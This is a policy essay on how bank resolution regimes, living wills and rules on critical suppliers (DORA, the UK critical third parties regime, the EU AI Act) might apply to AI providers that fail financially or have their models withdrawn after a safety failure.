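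WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which small investors' trades began to match AI-generated sentiment about shares almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, but stopped matching it during outages. Chong reports that trading volume fell more among institutions. This is compatible with the finding about small investors, which concerns whether they bought or sold, not how much they traded.

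Outages can also reveal a danger that exists while the service is working. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study whether small investors who use ChatGPT tend to make the same trades, and concludes that this herding adds a new risk to the market. If so, part of the harm from dependence on one model comes from users getting the same advice, and a brief outage may reduce that harm.

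Technical failures have become more common as use has grown. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that the number of incidents at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with the GPT-3.5 period. Most had little effect on customers. Short failures like these give a company much more reason to prepare for losing a model for an afternoon than for losing one permanently.

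### Why the damage was limited

In all these cases, authorities or accidents removed one company's product while others kept working. If a provider that handles 40 percent of all requests disappears and its rivals absorb the work, their load rises by two-thirds. The load on the remaining providers would be five times normal if those handling 80 percent disappeared together. After the Fable order, customers did not even have to leave Anthropic, because they could go back to its older models.

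A safety failure could easily affect several providers at once, because they train their models in similar ways. The Fable dispute nearly raised this problem. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the ability that worried the government, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases by all the leading developers. If officials had agreed about GPT-5.5, they would have had to restrict it too to be consistent. They did not restrict it, so the effects of a simultaneous withdrawal remain unknown.

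The cases are also weak evidence about models whose removal would do serious damage, because governments partly chose when and how to act. Fable had been on the market for three days and ChatGPT for four months. Claude was more deeply embedded at the Pentagon, and the government gave itself six months to remove it. In the rule for stopping a suspect model, *C* is the cost of stopping, and in all three cases it was fairly low or officials could spread it over months. The cases show that governments will act under those conditions. If a government had quietly decided not to withdraw a model because doing so would cause too much damage, that decision would probably not appear in the record.

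People had not used any of the models long enough to forget how to work without it. That could change in military planning. Sankar said that preparing 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is 4,000 hours of work reduced to four. The figures come from a company that sells the software, but even with a tenth of that saving, the military could not quickly return to the old method if it lost every suitable model. It would need dozens of trained planners for each one it now employs, and it has little reason to keep the extra planners on the payroll while the software works.

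## How resolution regimes and living wills work, and what happened to them in 2023

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies' models took over its work. When one of the largest banks fails, its rivals may not be ready to take over its work. Since 2008, lawmakers have therefore looked for ways to keep such a bank serving its customers while its investors take the losses.

In the United States, Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest financial groups to write living wills that explain how each group could go through ordinary bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. Title II lets the FDIC take over a group if bankruptcy would do too much damage. Nobody has used Title II yet, but the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes how the agency would apply it to a global bank.

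### From Friday evening to Monday morning

A large American bank usually belongs to a parent company, which also owns a securities dealer and sometimes thousands of other subsidiaries. The parent does little business of its own. It raises money from investors, then lends it to the subsidiaries or buys their shares. Under the FDIC's preferred strategy, called "single point of entry", the agency would take over only the parent, and the subsidiaries would stay open.

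The decision needs approval from the Fed's board, the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary, much like the exception in the 1991 law. If the group's largest American subsidiary is a securities dealer or an insurer, another agency takes the FDIC's place. The Secretary must find, among other things, that the company is in default or close to it, that no private rescue is available, and that its bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability. If the company's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision. It can consider only whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for finding that the company was failing and was a financial company.

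The FDIC prefers to step in late on a Friday, after American markets close. German regulators learned why timing matters in 1974, when they shut Herstatt Bank in the middle of their working day. Herstatt had already received currency from other banks but had not yet paid for it in New York. According to Zhang, banks around the world then held back payments to one another.

Over the weekend the FDIC would set up a bridge company, the equivalent of a bridge bank for a whole group. It would move the parent's assets, including its subsidiaries, into the bridge company and leave the old shares and unsecured bonds in a receivership. It would also replace the executives responsible for the failure with people from a list it had already vetted. Most of the staff would keep their jobs.

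Trading partners could still disrupt the plan, because derivatives contracts often let one side cancel when the other fails. Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives positions, and most of its partners rushed to end theirs, according to Suska's *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (2017). In one dispute, Lehman claimed a partner owed it $484 million, while the partner claimed Lehman owed it $217 million. Title II stops partners from cancelling for one business day. If the FDIC moves the contracts, or the parent's guarantees of them, to the bridge company in that time, the failure no longer entitles the partners to cancel. Foreign courts might not have enforced this American rule, so in 2017 regulators made the biggest banks write similar terms into their contracts.

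The bridge company may also need cash, which the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury. At first it can borrow up to 10 percent of the failed group's assets. To borrow more than that, or for longer than 30 days, it needs an agreed repayment plan, and its limit then becomes 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The loans are meant to cover a shortage of cash, not losses. If the group's assets don't bring in enough to repay them, the FDIC must charge other financial companies for the rest.

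### How bondholders become owners

Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000. It owes 840 to depositors and other outside creditors and 100 to its parent company, which also owns all 60 of its equity. The parent raised its money by selling investors 100 of long-term bonds and 60 of shares. The bank then loses 75.

| | Group's assets | Bank's debts to depositors and other outsiders | Parent's bonds | Equity |
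|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 1,000 | 840 | 100 | 60 |
| After the loss | 925 | 840 | 100 | −15 |
| The bridge company takes over | 925 | 840 | none | 85 |
| Return to private owners | 925 | 840 | 25 | 60 |

After the loss, the bank owes 15 more than it owns. The FDIC has the bridge company, which succeeded the parent, cancel 75 of the 100 the bank owes it. This brings the bank's equity back to 60, and its depositors lose nothing. The bridge company owns that equity and the remaining 25 of the loan, together worth 85, and has no bonds to repay.

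To return the group to private hands, a successor company issues 60 of new shares and 25 of new bonds, and the receivership gives them to the old bondholders. The bondholders now own the company but have lost 15 of their 100, and the old shareholders have lost all 60 of theirs. The FDIC expects the process to take nine months or more, because creditors need time to file claims and the new securities require audited accounts and a prospectus. Some foreign authorities plan to convert the bonds into shares immediately, without a bridge company.

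A bail-in only works if the parent has issued enough bonds beforehand. Since 2022, an international standard called total loss-absorbing capacity has required most global banks to have equity and suitable long-term debt equal to at least 18 percent of their risk-weighted assets. If the group in the example has risk-weighted assets of 700, it needs 126 of this funding, and it has 160.

American rules also restrict short-term borrowing and derivatives at the parent company, so its creditors are mostly long-term bondholders, who know they may lose money and cannot demand repayment overnight. Other rules limit how many of these bonds a global bank can hold from other global banks, because a bail-in at one could otherwise damage the others.

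The plan would still fail if losses were large enough. If the bank lost 130, cancelling all the parent's bonds would leave only 30 of equity, perhaps too little to reopen with. The FDIC says it might then have to put the bank or the securities dealer through separate proceedings, in which depositors with balances above the insurance limit could lose money.

Other countries have similar powers. They follow the *Key Attributes*, a standard for resolution regimes that G20 leaders endorsed in 2011. Under this standard, summarised in the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), shareholders and unsecured creditors should bear losses in the same order as in a liquidation. Each global bank should also have a crisis management group, in which its home regulator prepares with regulators from the other main countries where it operates. Without such preparation, a foreign regulator worried about local depositors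 might seize the local subsidiary's assets and break up the banking group.

### What a living will contains

A living will starts by identifying a banking group's critical functions, its most valuable businesses and the legal entities that run them. It also lists the group's main trading partners, who holds its collateral, and which subsidiaries have guaranteed one another's debts. For each business that could be sold or wound down, it explains how that would be done.

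The funding section estimates how much cash and capital each important subsidiary would need after the parent failed. Bankruptcy is orderly only if the parent files while it can still meet those needs, so the group also sets triggers for bringing the decision to its directors in time.

*Shared services* are a less obvious problem. If one subsidiary runs the computers for the whole group and shuts down for lack of money, a sound bank elsewhere in the group can stop working too. Regulators have recommended that such subsidiaries hold enough resources to operate for six months without help from the parent. Banks have also rewritten their contracts so that outside suppliers can't end them just because the group is in resolution.

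Zhang cites a GAO review in which banks spent between 55,000 and about a million staff hours a year on their living wills, at a cost of $500,000 to $105 million. The complete plans are confidential, and Suska says they run to tens of thousands of pages.

The Fed and the FDIC review each plan. If they jointly find it "not credible", the bank has to correct it, usually within 90 days. If it doesn't, they can demand more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities. After another two years they can make it sell businesses.

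In April 2016 the Fed and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Fed alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Citigroup was the only one of the eight largest American groups whose plan neither agency rejected. Among other faults, JPMorgan could not reliably estimate how much cash its main subsidiaries would need.

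Wells Fargo's second attempt at a living will still had weaknesses in its legal structure and shared services. That December the agencies barred the bank from setting up banks abroad or buying non-bank businesses. They lifted the ban the next April, after the bank had fixed the faults. This is good evidence that regulators once took living wills seriously enough to punish a large bank over them.

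In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a banking group must automatically file a living will from $50 billion to $250 billion. The eight largest groups now file every two years and most other filers every three. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the agencies issued their first general guidance for large domestic banks outside the top eight in 2024, and those banks' next plans were due on 1 October 2025.

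The FDIC also collects plans from insured banks. In April 2025 it stopped asking them to invent a failure scenario or describe how a bridge bank would operate, and focused more on the information it would need to sell a bank over a weekend. That November, regulators eased part of the long-term debt requirement for the largest banking groups.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The banking turmoil that began in March 2023 tested resolution regimes and living wills. Credit Suisse and three American regional banks, which together held more than $1 trillion in assets, soon closed or needed rescuing, according to the BIS's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026).

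Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the first large bank to fail in 2023, had about $200 billion in assets and many customers in the technology industry. More than 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured. Over 40 percent of its assets were in bonds and similar securities that it planned to hold to maturity, and these had lost value as interest rates rose.

On Wednesday 8 March SVB announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday, together more than four-fifths of the bank's deposits. The 1984 run on Continental Illinois was considered fast, and it took about 30 percent of that bank's funding over ten days. California's bank regulator closed SVB on Friday and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

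At first the FDIC promised full payment only to insured depositors. But customers of similar banks were also starting to withdraw money, and investors were demanding that the government protect all depositors. One of those investors was David Sacks, who later became a White House adviser and ruled out a federal bailout for AI in 2025. On the day SVB closed, he wrote "Stop this crisis NOW" and urged officials to announce that all depositors would be safe, but he wasn't asking them to help shareholders.

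On Sunday evening the FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury protected all depositors at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, using the exception in the 1991 law that they had invoked for Wachovia. The Fed also offered every bank one-year loans against its bonds, valuing the bonds at their original price instead of their lower market price.

This bailed out SVB's uninsured depositors, but not its owners. The FDIC moved the business to a bridge bank and two weeks later sold much of it to First Citizens, a North Carolina bank. The FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion, which the law requires it to recover from other banks.

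Long-term bondholders could in principle have borne that loss if SVB had owed them $20 billion. The FSB concluded that all three American banks would have benefited from such debt. It also found that the authorities had little planning information and almost no time to prepare.

Zhang emphasizes that SVB had filed a resolution plan only the year before. In it, SVB proposed that the bank be sold whole or in parts, which it said would cause minimal disruption. Zhang thinks officials discarded the plan and could have used Title II instead.

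This description is unfair, because officials closed the bank, ran it temporarily and sold it, which is roughly what the plan proposed. SVB was too small to need a Title I living will, so the plan was the kind that the FDIC collects from insured banks. Title II does not apply to insured banks. It could have covered SVB's parent, but almost all the business was in the bank, and the FDIC considers ordinary receivership better for groups like that. The officials also guaranteed uninsured deposits and set up emergency lending for the whole industry, and these measures are better evidence for Zhang's argument.

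### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a global bank with a complete resolution plan, so it was a much better test. After years of scandals and poor results at the bank, customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day in October 2022. It got through that month because it had about 230 billion francs in assets it could easily turn into cash.

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun preparing for a failure that summer. It valued the bank twice for a possible bail-in, worked through the legal problems with American and British regulators, and cut the time it would need for a resolution to five days.

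In March 2023, a week after SVB's collapse, customers began to leave Credit Suisse again. The bank had delayed its annual accounts, and a large shareholder had ruled out putting in more money. On Wednesday 15 March it asked the Swiss National Bank for emergency loans, and that evening the central bank and FINMA announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and cash requirements. By Sunday the bank was no longer viable because it was running out of cash, though its capital was still above the legal minimum.

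FINMA had the bail-in ready, and foreign regulators had received near-final documents on Saturday morning. But on Sunday the authorities chose to merge Credit Suisse with UBS, the other big Swiss bank.

| | The merger | The prepared bail-in |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Got CHF 3 billion of UBS shares | Would have lost everything |
| Holders of "AT1" bonds, CHF 16 billion | Lost everything | Would have lost everything |
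| Holders of other loss-absorbing bonds, over CHF 50 billion | Lost nothing | Would have become the owners |
| New central bank lending | Up to CHF 200 billion, half of it backed by the state | CHF 100 billion, backed by the state |
| Result | Credit Suisse became part of UBS | A separate bank with new managers and a capital ratio of about 44 percent |

The state also promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on some of Credit Suisse's assets, but UBS would bear the first CHF 5 billion. An emergency decree removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger.

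AT1, or Additional Tier 1, bonds are bank debt that pays high interest but can lose all its value if the bank gets into serious trouble. Under the terms of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, government support triggered a full write-down. Investors were furious because shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, kept something. Other banks' AT1 bonds fell sharply the next day, and regulators in the European Union and Britain had to reassure investors that they would make shareholders bear losses first. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-down was unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

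The Swiss authorities preferred the merger because it would reassure customers and markets immediately, while a bail-in would have imposed losses on the holders of more than CHF 50 billion of bonds, with unpredictable effects on other banks. They also saw legal and practical risks in converting the bonds, and feared that customers might not return to an independent Credit Suisse however much capital it had. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that winding up such a bank was legally possible but that "the economic damage would be considerable" (BusinessLIVE, 2023).

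The worry about customers was the most serious. A bail-in replaces lost capital, but Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and was failing because people no longer trusted it with their money. A bail-in would have raised its capital ratio to 44 percent, several times what regulators normally require, which should have reassured anyone worried about losses. But it could not have restored the bank's reputation, and rich clients could easily move their money to another bank.

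The state lost no money in the end. Credit Suisse had repaid the state-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August. That outcome doesn't show that the risk was small when the government took it.

### Zhang and the defenders

One of Zhang's two main criticisms of resolution regimes is that they deal with one bank at a time, which is too narrow for a panic in which people fear for many banks. If the authorities impose losses on one bank's creditors, creditors of similar banks have more reason to withdraw their money, as Wachovia's creditors did after Washington Mutual closed. Deposit insurance and emergency lending to all banks work better in a panic because they protect banks that have not failed yet.

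Second, officials won't try a new procedure in an emergency even when it suits the problem. They rarely know at the start whether the trouble is limited to one bank, a mistake could cause a recession, and bailouts have worked before. Zhang writes in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation*, a short version of his argument, that regulators "bail out first, rationalize later". Each time officials avoid the new procedure, investors have less reason to believe they will ever use it.

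The two American cases support the first criticism reasonably well. Officials guaranteed SVB's uninsured depositors during the panic. When First Republic, a slightly larger bank, failed seven weeks later, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan without using the exception. By then the Fed's emergency lending had been available for weeks and the worst of the panic was over. The authorities seem able to resolve a fairly large bank once something else has eased the panic at other banks.

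Credit Suisse fits the second criticism better. Zhang himself considers its problems specific to that bank, which should have made it a good candidate for resolution. The authorities had money, documents and foreign support ready, but still chose not to resolve the bank.

The FSB found in 2021 that the reforms since 2008 had made large banks stronger and easier to resolve, and that the benefits exceeded the costs, though governments were still supporting some failing banks. In its 2023 review, it concluded that the international resolution framework was sound because it had given the Swiss authorities an "executable alternative" to the merger. FINMA said it would have carried out that alternative, a bail-in, if the merger talks had failed.

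The FSB was judging a standard it had written, and it consulted the authorities whose decisions it was reviewing. It could show that the bail-in was ready, but not that it would have worked. Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, admitted that until his agency had resolved a global bank "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The FSB also found unfinished work. It wanted governments to have public money ready to lend to banks in resolution. It also wanted regulators to settle legal problems with foreign bondholders in advance, and to prepare to sell all or part of a bank in addition to converting its bonds.

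Suska makes a more modest case for living wills. He accepts that no bank can write a plan that it could simply follow in a crisis, so living wills cannot end too big to fail. But he thinks they still help supervision, because they give regulators better data, make executives more accountable and push them to think about how their bank could fail. This fits the FDIC's report that banks have reduced their number of legal entities and now consider how easy the group would be to resolve before they create new ones. Lehman had more than 7,000 legal entities, and nobody could untangle them quickly.

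Zhang doubts that these benefits are large. A bank's first plans may have been expensive and instructive, but updating the eleventh is routine, and regulators who ignored the plans in 2023 will find it hard to tell a bank that its own is not credible. He is probably right that banks learn less from each new plan. But a simpler structure is useful even if regulators never follow the plan, because it also makes a bank easier to sell quickly. FINMA's preparations, for example, gave officials a recent valuation of Credit Suisse when they negotiated with UBS.

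Zhang wants regulators to make the regime credible by practising on smaller firms, whose failures would matter but would not wreck the economy. He suggests lowering the threshold from $250 billion of assets to about $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 banking groups.

Title II, however, has no size threshold to lower. The Treasury Secretary can use it only after finding that a company's ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and few companies with $25 billion in assets would meet that condition outside a panic. Lowering the threshold for living wills would therefore produce many more of them but hardly any practice in using Title II. To get the practice Zhang wants, Congress would also have to let the FDIC use Title II when the financial system was not in danger.

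### Switzerland with one big bank

Zhang thinks Switzerland cannot practise resolution, because UBS is its only remaining large bank and has a balance sheet about twice the country's annual output. He sees no chance of saving the Swiss resolution regime. But merging Credit Suisse with UBS also allowed the authorities to avoid a bail-in in 2023. If UBS failed, no Swiss bank could buy it, so a government that did not want to nationalise it or sell it to foreigners would have a stronger reason to carry out the bail-in.

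The main Swiss reform, which concerns how UBS's Swiss bank funds its foreign subsidiaries, aims to make that choice less likely to arise and easier if it does. Suppose a bank values its foreign subsidiaries at 50 and has to sell them in a crisis for 20, a loss of 30. If it holds only 25 of equity against them, the other 5 comes out of the equity that supports its business at home, so the bank may put off the sale even though it needs the cash. If it holds 45, it can sell and still have 15 left.

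The Swiss government wanted UBS to back the full value of its foreign subsidiaries with equity (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026). On 23 September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 for 90 percent instead (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). A lower-house committee voted 13 to 12 for the same figure on 24 November (Colliander, *Bakslag för UBS*, 2026), and UBS expects to need about $16 billion of extra capital.

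The banking lobby attacked the committee's decision within hours and warned of consequences far beyond UBS (*Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council* (2026)). UBS's options range from holding billions of dollars of additional capital to shrinking its international business, according to *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?* (Foy, 2026). If UBS shrank abroad, Switzerland would have a smaller bank to resolve and would need to persuade fewer foreign regulators over a weekend.

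## Rules outside banking that keep a service running when its supplier fails

Several laws outside bank resolution deal with suppliers that customers can't easily do without. Some let officials run a failed company, some make customers prepare to leave a supplier, and one lets officials withdraw an AI model. None would give a government the powers over an AI provider that the FDIC has over a bank.

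| Rule | Reach over AI providers today | Financial failure | Safety failure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK special administration | None | Keeps the company running until a sale | Not covered | Applies only to listed industries |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Indirect, through financial firms' exit plans | Customers prepare to leave | Supervisors can make financial firms stop using a designated supplier | Covers only finance, and no AI developer is designated |
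| UK critical third parties regime | No AI developer among the first four companies | Supplier prepares for the end of a service | Partly covered | Covers only services to finance |
| US designation of non-banks | Probably none | Makes failure less likely | Not covered | Applies only to financial companies |
| EU AI Act | Direct | Not covered | The Commission can have a model withdrawn | No plan for the model's users |

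### How Britain kept Bulb running

When a British company becomes insolvent, an administrator normally runs it for the benefit of its creditors, and can shut down its service if that would raise more money for them. In a *special administration*, the administrator's first duty is to keep the service running. Parliament has created such procedures for water companies, railways and, in the Energy Act 2011, energy suppliers.

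Bulb, which had about 1.7 million customers, was the first energy supplier to go into special administration. It bought gas and electricity wholesale and sold them to households. In 2021 wholesale prices rose sharply while a price cap limited what suppliers could charge, and more than two dozen suppliers failed. The regulator, Ofgem, normally moves a failed supplier's customers to a rival, much as the FDIC moves deposits to a healthy bank. But a rival that took on all of Bulb's customers at once would have had to buy their energy at crisis prices and sell it at a loss.

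On 24 November 2021 the High Court put Bulb into special administration and appointed administrators from the advisory firm Teneo. The government agreed to lend up to £1.69 billion so that Bulb could keep buying energy and paying its staff. Customers kept their accounts and supply. The government did not let the administrators buy energy far in advance, so they were exposed when prices jumped again after Russia invaded Ukraine.

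The administrators spent much of 2022 looking for a buyer. In October, Octopus Energy agreed to take the remaining 1.5 million or so customers, and the transfer took effect on 20 December, almost 13 months after the court order. Under the deal, the government financed energy purchases for those customers over the winter, and Octopus had to repay the money later. Three competitors challenged the sale in court and lost.

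In November 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, expected the rescue to cost £6.5 billion. The final cost was far lower because wholesale prices then fell and Octopus repaid almost £3 billion by 2024. The state would have paid much more if prices had stayed high.

Bulb's owners lost their company, and the public money paid to keep its customers supplied. A government would want roughly the same outcome if an AI provider failed financially. But no British law provides for special administration of an AI provider, so Parliament would have to pass one.

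Bulb was also an easier case than an AI provider would be. Gas is the same whoever sells it, so customers had nothing to relearn when they moved to Octopus. Bulb's administrators needed only money and a billing system, whereas those running an AI provider would also need chips and engineers who understood the model. A special administrator would be the wrong person to put in charge during a safety failure, because the administrator's job is to keep the service going.

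### Exit plans under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead makes customers prepare to lose a supplier. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology in general, and *The AI Resilience Gap* notes that this includes any AI system that supports a financial service.

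A bank that uses an outside company's model to screen payments for fraud needs an exit strategy if that work counts as a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier's failure and for a decline in the quality of its service, according to the act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The requirement on quality would cover a model whose answers get worse without an outage. The bank has to identify alternatives, write a plan for moving the work and its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan.

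The contract must also let the bank recover its data if the supplier becomes insolvent, and it must set a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves away from it. Before signing, the bank has to consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and how bankruptcy law would affect the contract.

These rules would work best if a healthy supplier chose to leave the market. A bankrupt supplier may be unable to pay for computing power, whatever its contract promises. After a safety failure, the transition period could keep a dangerous model running for longer. If a government had ordered the supplier to switch the model off, the supplier could not lawfully continue the service, and the bank would depend entirely on its own fallback. DORA requires the bank to have contingency measures for this, but they may not work if hundreds of other banks need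 the same rival supplier at once.

DORA's second part deals with this shared dependence. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and the European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole sector. They must consider how much damage a large operational failure at the supplier would do, how important its financial customers are, how far critical functions depend on it, and how hard it would be to replace. They also include indirect reliance, so a bank that uses a model through another software company still counts as depending on the model's developer.

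In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining, but the authorities have set no timetable.

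A company can also apply to be designated, and the authorities must decide within six months. Designation might reassure cautious banks. Lenders would also learn from it that supervisors considered the company hard to replace, which could encourage them to expect a rescue.

A designated supplier gets a lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, it faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. The supplier faces no such penalty for rejecting the overseer's recommendations, but it has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation.

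American AI developers would be harder to oversee than European ones. A designated company from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within a year to keep its financial customers. The overseer can inspect offices in the company's home country only if the company consents and that country's government does not object.

As a last resort, DORA lets national supervisors order financial firms to suspend their use of a designated supplier's service or end their contracts with the supplier. Supervisors could use this power after a safety failure in an AI model if the failure threatened the financial firms using it. They must consider whether stopping would endanger those firms' services, and give the firms time to carry out their exit plans. Few other laws combine a power to stop a service with preparation for doing without it.

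The procedure can take five months, though, before anyone has to stop using the model. The supplier gets 30 days to comment before the overseer issues its recommendations and 60 days to respond to them. A national supervisor that is still dissatisfied warns the financial firm and can take up to 60 more days to decide whether to order it to stop using the model. That delay might be acceptable for a model that makes slightly worse credit decisions each month, but not for one that is helping criminals break into banks. The order also binds only financial firms, so the supplier could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

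### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, usually after a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The Treasury expected each decision to take about six months (HM Treasury, 2024). The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the subsidiaries through which Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle serve British customers (UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*).

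None of the four is a specialist AI developer. In April, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The July designations met only the cloud part of that demand. The government says it may add more companies, and the law sets no limit on the number.

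A designated company has to manage the risks to the services it provides to the financial sector, and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators' rules also require it to prepare for a service ending, including by helping customers transfer their work and recover their data. The regulators can demand information, make rules for the company and, as a sanction, stop it from supplying financial firms.

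The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight of a designated supplier covers only the resilience of its services to British financial firms, and that designation is different from authorisation, the permission a bank needs to operate. The regulators therefore can't make a supplier hold more capital, as they can with a bank, or take it over when it runs out of money.

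The cloud designations give regulators some indirect influence over AI. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators can ask Amazon how it would cope with a data-centre failure. But Anthropic decides when to change or retire the model, and this regime gives regulators no direct authority over Anthropic. They can still require the bank to plan for losing Claude, because British financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

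### American designation of non-banks

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. The company must then meet stricter standards, which can include holding more capital. These standards make a financial failure less likely but do not provide a way to keep the company's services running if it fails.

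The Council has used the power four times, on AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife, all in 2013 and 2014. None is still designated. MetLife won a court case against its designation, and the Council withdrew the other three, according to the American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would make designation harder. The Council would first try to address a risky activity across the whole market, working with existing regulators. It would consider designating a company only if that failed, and would then have to show that the benefits justified the costs, including any cost to economic growth. A company would normally get 180 days to fix the problem before the Council began a full investigation. Comments on the proposal closed on 14 May, and the 2023 guidance, which makes designation easier, applies until the Council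 adopts a replacement.

The proposal would also require the Council to assess how likely a company is to get into trouble, which Basel's score for banks leaves out. A huge, healthy company might therefore avoid designation until its finances weakened, when extra capital would be hardest to raise.

An AI provider would probably not count as a non-bank financial company under the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines one as a company whose financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets. Some data processing for banks counts as a financial activity, but a company that also sells its model to programmers, hospitals and shops is unlikely to come near 85 percent. A similar revenue test would probably stop the FDIC from using its Title II powers on an AI provider.

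The Council could still treat banks' dependence on AI as a risky activity. Its proposed list of vulnerabilities includes important services supplied by a few companies that nobody could replace quickly. It could ask bank regulators to tighten their rules on how banks use AI, although they don't have to follow its formal recommendations. If a market has no financial regulator of its own, the Council could only suggest new laws to Congress.

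### Withdrawal under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that gives officials direct power over the model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before doing so it may discuss the problem with the provider, and it can accept binding promises to fix it instead. A provider that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

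The Commission could not use this power to keep a bankrupt provider's model available, because the power is meant for safety failures and breaches of the Act.

The EU AI Act does not require the European Commission to arrange a replacement for a model it withdraws, or the provider to keep an older version ready. It mentions backup plans as one way to make "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring, more robust, but the makers of those systems can choose whether to have them. *The AI Resilience Gap* reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

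If the Commission withdrew a widely used model, how well its users coped would depend partly on which other laws applied to them. Banks should have a tested exit plan because DORA requires one for important functions. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires large hospitals to plan for disruptions but has no rules on leaving a supplier as detailed as DORA's. Many other businesses have no legal duty to plan for losing a model.

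## What a resolution plan for an AI provider would have to contain

A bank's living will is mainly a plan to keep critical functions going while investors take the losses. An AI provider would need two plans, one for keeping its models running after a financial failure and one for moving users' work off a dangerous model after a safety failure. Both would need the same information about who uses each model and where it runs.

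| Part of the bank regime | Counterpart in a financial failure | Counterpart in a safety failure | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cash falls to the amount a handover needs | Evidence of serious danger | The first could; the second has no measure like a capital ratio |
| Deciding authority | A bankruptcy court or a new agency | A safety regulator or a minister | Partly |
| List of critical functions | Uses that other people depend on | The same list, with the danger of each use | Only in European finance, in part |
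| Separable parts | Serving today's models, apart from training new ones | One model or ability, apart from the rest | Partly |
| Resources set aside | Cash to run the service until a sale | Computing capacity for fallbacks | Could be built |
| Stay on contract terminations | Suppliers keep supplying if someone pays them | No equivalent; the provider needs a release from its promises of service | Partly, in bankruptcy law |
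| Temporary operator | A cloud company or public body | No equivalent for the dangerous model | Could be built |
| Rehearsal | An outside team runs the service for a day | Customers work without the model for a day | Could be built |

The list of critical functions would be harder to compile than a bank's. A bank can see the payments it handles, but an AI provider often doesn't know what customers do with its model, especially when they get it inside another company's software. Customers would have to report their own critical uses. Many would exaggerate how critical their uses are, because the plan would protect critical uses longest, so registering a use should come with an obligation. For example, a hospital that registers its prescription checks might have to prove every year that it can do them without the model.

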